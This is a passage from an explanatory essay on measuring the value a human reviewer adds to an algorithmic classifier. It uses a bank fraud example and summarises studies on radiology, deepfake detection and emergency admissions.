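The employee adds 0.51 points to what the classifier achieves alone. This is 14% of the total gain, although she supplies 35% of the information when the label comes first.

The two shares differ because information affects the payoff only when it changes the action, and her observation changes the action for just 5.9% of payments.

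Unflagged payments account for about three fifths of the bits she adds but less than half of the points. Her observation is worth 1.41 points on average after an alert and 0.29 after "noise". The bank should therefore show her only the alerts if a review costs half a point, but every payment if it costs a fifth of a point.

### Information that changes no decision

Suppose a better classifier always gives a probability of fraud of either 3% or 97%. Both kinds of error are equally bad, so the cut-off is 50%. The reviewer's evidence can at most double or halve the odds. Doubling the odds raises 3% to 5.8%, and halving them lowers 97% to 94.2%. Neither change crosses the cut-off, so her evidence never changes the right action and her decision value is zero.

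A reviewer who answers yes or no, and is right two times out of three in either state, still provides information. Her yes doubles the odds that the true answer is yes, and her no halves them. On average, her answer removes about 0.01 of the 0.19 bits of uncertainty that the classifier leaves.

The value of her information is zero only for some payoffs. If a miss cost 19 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off would be 5%, and her suspicion would be enough to stop a payment that the classifier put at 3%.

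The same dependence on payoffs appears in the running example. Choosing the right action instead of the wrong one is worth 30 points for a fraud and 20 for an honest payment. The table below divides the same 50 points differently and leaves the classifier and the employee unchanged:

| At stake on a fraud | At stake on an honest payment | Cut-off | Gain from the label alone | Added by the employee | Her share of the gain |
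|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 10% | 0.98 | 1.32 | 57% |
| 30 | 20 | 40% | 3.08 | 0.51 | 14% |
| 10 | 40 | 80% | 0 | 0.62 | 100% |

Her share of the information is 35% in every row. Her share of the gain is lowest at the 40% cut-off because the designers set the classifier's threshold for it. At the 80% cut-off, used earlier for calling the police, an alert alone never justifies action.

Bits and points are nevertheless related. Let value(c) be what her observation adds at cut-off c when the two stakes sum to 1 point. Then

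incremental information = (1 / ln 2) ∫ value(c) / [c(1 − c)] dc

with the integral running over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. Incremental information therefore adds up her value over every possible cut-off and gives the most weight to cut-offs near 0 and 100%. This makes it a reasonable measure if the bank will use her evidence for many different decisions or doesn't yet know the payoffs. It is a poor guide to a single decision with known payoffs.

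Guo and colleagues use the link between cut-offs and payoffs to compare sources without choosing one set of payoffs. If one source is at least as valuable as another at every cut-off, it is at least as valuable for every decision about the same state. Among five models that detect heart problems from chest X-rays, one was more informative than the others at every cut-off they tried. A bank could compare two reviewers this way, though often each will be better at some cut-offs.

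### When two sources are worth more together

A source's marginal value is the value it adds to the information a person already has. Amin and colleagues distinguish this from the source's stand-alone value and prove that the ratio of the two can be any number from zero upwards. If an AI mainly summarises an X-ray that an expert has already read, its marginal value to the expert is close to zero, even if it would help a novice a great deal.

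The marginal value exceeds the stand-alone value when two sources together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease only to 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If their errors are independent, two flags raise it to 83.1%. The two sources together can therefore be worth a lot even though each alone may be worth almost nothing because it never changes the treatment.

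The same thing happens in the running example at the 80% cut-off. The label alone is worth nothing and the employee alone is worth 0.12 points, but together they are worth 0.62 points.

If the bank hides the classifier's full score from her, her contribution rises from 0.111 to 0.134 bits but, at the original payoffs, falls from 0.94 to 0.51 points. The detail in the score doesn't improve decisions when the classifier acts alone, because the classifier then only compares the score with a threshold to produce the label. The detail does help when she can weigh it against her own evidence. A bank that hid the score to increase her share of the information would therefore reduce how much she improves its decisions.

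### Estimating the added value from records

None of this requires bell curves if the bank has suitable records. In Guo and colleagues' notation, the added value of the employee's observation is

R(label and observation) − R(label)

where R is the highest expected payoff that anyone could achieve with the sources in brackets. An analyst can estimate both terms with the two fitted models described earlier, with and without her confidence rating, but has to score them by payoff instead of bits:

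1. For each payment, take each model's probability of fraud and choose the action with the higher expected payoff.
2. Look up what each action would have earned, given the payment's true state.
3. Subtract the payoff under the label-only model from the payoff under the model with both sources.
4. Average the differences over all payments.

The observation can be anything a model can process, including written notes. In the X-ray study, Guo and colleagues used radiologists' reports as the observation and blood test results as the true state. The reports added value to all five models, and each model added at least 20% of the total available value beyond what the reports contained.

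The estimate depends on how well the probabilities match observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues prove that the error from poor calibration is at most twice the range of payoffs times the average calibration error. In the bank's case, payoffs range from −20 to 10, so an average calibration error of one percentage point could put the estimate off by up to 0.6 points, more than the 0.51 points the bank is trying to measure. This is the worst case, but it is a good reason to try several models. When Guo and colleagues used three kinds of model to estimate the value of the information in X-rays, the highest estimate was 43% above the lowest.

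### What people achieve with the information

The method above measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain from the employee's observation. To find what the bank actually gains, an analyst who knows the true states can compare the employee's actions with the classifier's labels on the same payments.

In the log of 10,000 payments, she released 667 that the classifier had flagged. Of these, 400 were honest, which gained 20 points each, and 267 were frauds, which lost 30 points each. She was right in 60% of these decisions, but together they lost 10 points, so the bank would have done about as well if she had never overruled an alert. She also stopped 521 unflagged payments, 239 of them frauds, and those decisions gained 1,530 points in total.

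Altogether she added 0.15 points per payment, less than a third of the 0.51 possible. Her entire gain came from unflagged payments, so she should demand stronger evidence before overruling an alert. The inattentive reviewer, who answers one payment in ten at random, lowers the payoff by 0.35 points compared with the classifier alone.

Measuring this gain takes many payments, since only those on which she and the classifier differ affect it. Even with 10,000 payments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.32 points, so the bank can't rule out that she adds nothing.

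Amin and colleagues show that, for losses such as squared error, the improvement a person gets from an AI equals the AI's marginal value minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the AI makes her decisions worse. The same subtraction works for payoffs in points. The label could raise the employee's unaided payoff by about 1.6 points, but she gains about 1.3, and the difference is the penalty.

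The loss was much larger in an experiment on deepfakes, videos altered or generated by AI, that Guo and colleagues analysed. The 5,524 participants said how likely each video was to be fake, saw a model's prediction, and could then revise their answers. The total possible value was the gain an ideal decision-maker could get from all the recorded answers and predictions plus seven features of the videos, such as blurriness. The model's predictions contained about 65% of this value, people's initial answers 15%, and their revised answers 30%.

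The revised answers therefore contained less than half as much value as the prediction on the participants' screens. Guo and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI without processing the information in its predictions. But copying the predictions would have produced answers with about 65% of the value, so it seems more likely that people used them inconsistently or too little. The analysis may also have lost some value, because pooling people's answers makes each less informative if one person's "70%" means something different from another's.

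A model with more information to add doesn't necessarily help people more. Guo and colleagues asked 421 participants to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two equally accurate models. One model had more to add because it also used two features whose meaning the researchers had disguised from participants. When participants saw only the predictions, this model reduced their error by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for the other model. It did better only when the display highlighted features that gave it information people lacked, reducing error by 6.9 points compared with 5.3. Across all displays, the difference between the models was not statistically significant.

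### The cost of counting evidence twice

Correlation neglect is one way to misuse a second source. It means treating the source as independent when it partly repeats what one already knows. Amin and colleagues calculate the resulting loss for a person who estimates a number with an AI's help. They measure the quality of each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error, and the overlap by the fraction of the AI's cues that the person already has.

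If the overlap is below one half, a person who ignores the overlap still benefits from the AI. Above one half, a weak AI makes her estimates worse, because double counting harms them more than the new information helps. Suppose the overlap is 67% and the person's evidence is as precise as what she knew beforehand. The AI then makes her estimates worse if its precision is below 68% of hers. Between 68% and 110%, the person with the AI does better than either alone, and above 110% the AI alone does best. If the overlap is above 75%, the combination is never best.

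Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI improves and people don't learn to use it better. This depends on people ignoring the overlap entirely. In the same model, a person who allowed for the overlap correctly would always do at least as well as the AI alone. Kong and colleagues' participants took some account of it, so the real thresholds probably lie between these two cases.

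Suppose the bank's classifier shows its full score and the correlation between the two observers is 0.5 within each true state. An employee who allowed for the correlation would add 0.17 points to the classifier's payoff, but one who treated the score as independent would add only 0.06. At a correlation of 0.6, the same mistake would lower the payoff by 0.09 points, even though her evidence still contains some new information. She becomes overconfident because, when both observers err in the same direction, she takes their agreement as confirmation.

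### Testing for human information in past decisions

Many organisations have no confidence ratings, only records of the actions people took. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to test from such records whether people can distinguish cases for which an algorithm has identical inputs. If people can't, their decisions should be unrelated to the outcomes after accounting for those inputs.

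The test has three steps:

1. Pair cases with identical inputs, or nearly identical ones if there are too few exact matches.
2. Within each pair, swap the two human decisions with probability one half. Repeat this to create, say, 1,000 artificial datasets.
3. Count the errors in each artificial dataset. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all of them, the people probably used information that the algorithm lacks.

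Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to US emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians decided whom to admit. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as pulse and haemoglobin into a number from 0 to 23. An admission counted as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home counted as an error if the patient died or was readmitted within 30 days.

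Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. Chance would produce such a result in fewer than one test in a thousand. Physicians may, for example, have asked about blood thinners, which increase the risk of severe bleeding but are not among the score's inputs.

The physicians were less accurate than the score mostly because they were more cautious, although a comparison of accuracy alone would have suggested replacing them. Their decisions were correct for 55% of patients, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been correct for 79%. But that rule would have missed 27% of the patients with adverse outcomes, and the physicians missed about 1%. The d′ calculated from the published rates is similar for both, at about 1.6 for the physicians and between 1.4 and 1.7 for the score, depending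 on its threshold.

The study's definition of an adverse outcome is a weakness because it includes urgent treatment in hospital, which only admitted patients could receive. If a patient went home, bled and recovered without returning, the records would show a correct discharge. Alur and colleagues reply that they could observe readmissions and that a different specialist usually decided on the treatment. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and some of the 42 pairs may reflect it. Banks have a similar difficulty with payments that nobody investigates.

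*Discretion in the Loop (2025)* adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions are meant to change students' outcomes. This makes a link between actions and outcomes harder to interpret. The advisers may have chosen the right students, but effective help would produce a link even if it were given at random.

The result also depends on what the analyst holds constant. If a bank compares payments with the same label, it tests whether reviewers add anything to the label. If it compares payments with the same score, it tests whether they add anything to this classifier. To test whether they add something that no algorithm could extract from the same data, the bank has to compare payments that match on all the classifier's inputs. Even if they do, an algorithm with more data might replace them.

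### Finding where the human helps

Exact matching tends to produce groups too small to analyze separately. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) divided 2,893 of the same patients into 669 groups with identical inputs, most with only a handful of patients. These groups are enough to show that physicians add information on average, but not to identify the patients for whom they add it. Grouping patients by score instead gave larger groups, and the physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes at most values of the score.

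In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) offer a compromise between these two ways of grouping. They group cases together if no model in a chosen class can predict the outcome much better than chance within the group. Formally, the covariance between each model's prediction and the outcome must be at most a small number α. If human judgments vary with the outcome inside such a group, predicting from those judgments can beat every model in the class. The mean squared error falls by at least four times the squared covariance between judgment and outcome, minus 2α.

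They tested this with eight leading models and three radiologists who looked for collapsed lung tissue in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But for 148 patients, or 29.6%, all eight models answered "yes", so none could separate the sick from the healthy in this group. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients in the group and still detected 84.0% of the sick.

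These results show that the radiologists had information the models lacked, but not that it would have improved decisions. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 healthy patients but missed 17 sick ones, so she was right 107 times, while the models were right 106 times. The other two radiologists were right 97 and 107 times. After a "no" from any of the three, the probability of disease was still between 47% and 59%. If patients were treated whenever that probability exceeded 40%, the cut-off used for the bank's payments, no single radiologist's answer should have changed the decision.

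The radiologists' information may also be less than it appears, because the true states came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, who may make the same mistakes.

### Information that leaves no trace

Tests based on past decisions can detect only the information that people acted on. A reviewer who always follows the classifier's label may know a great deal about her customers, but her record will look the same as that of someone who knows nothing. The same is true of a perfectly rational reviewer whose evidence is never strong enough to change her decision.

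A yes-or-no decision also doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it was. In the running example, the ideal employee's observation adds 0.134 bits of information about the label, but her actions reveal only 0.065 of those bits. The emergency physicians admitted 86% of their patients, so their records reveal little about any differences they noticed among those they admitted.

Guo and colleagues' method has the same limitation when the human's decisions are the only record of what she knew. They assume that any information people use will eventually show up as variation in their decisions. This is reasonable, but it doesn't cover information that people have and don't use. A low estimate could therefore mean either that the reviewer has nothing to add and the bank could do without her, or that she knows things she doesn't act on and the bank should change how she works. The bank can tell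 which by collecting her ratings before she sees the label.
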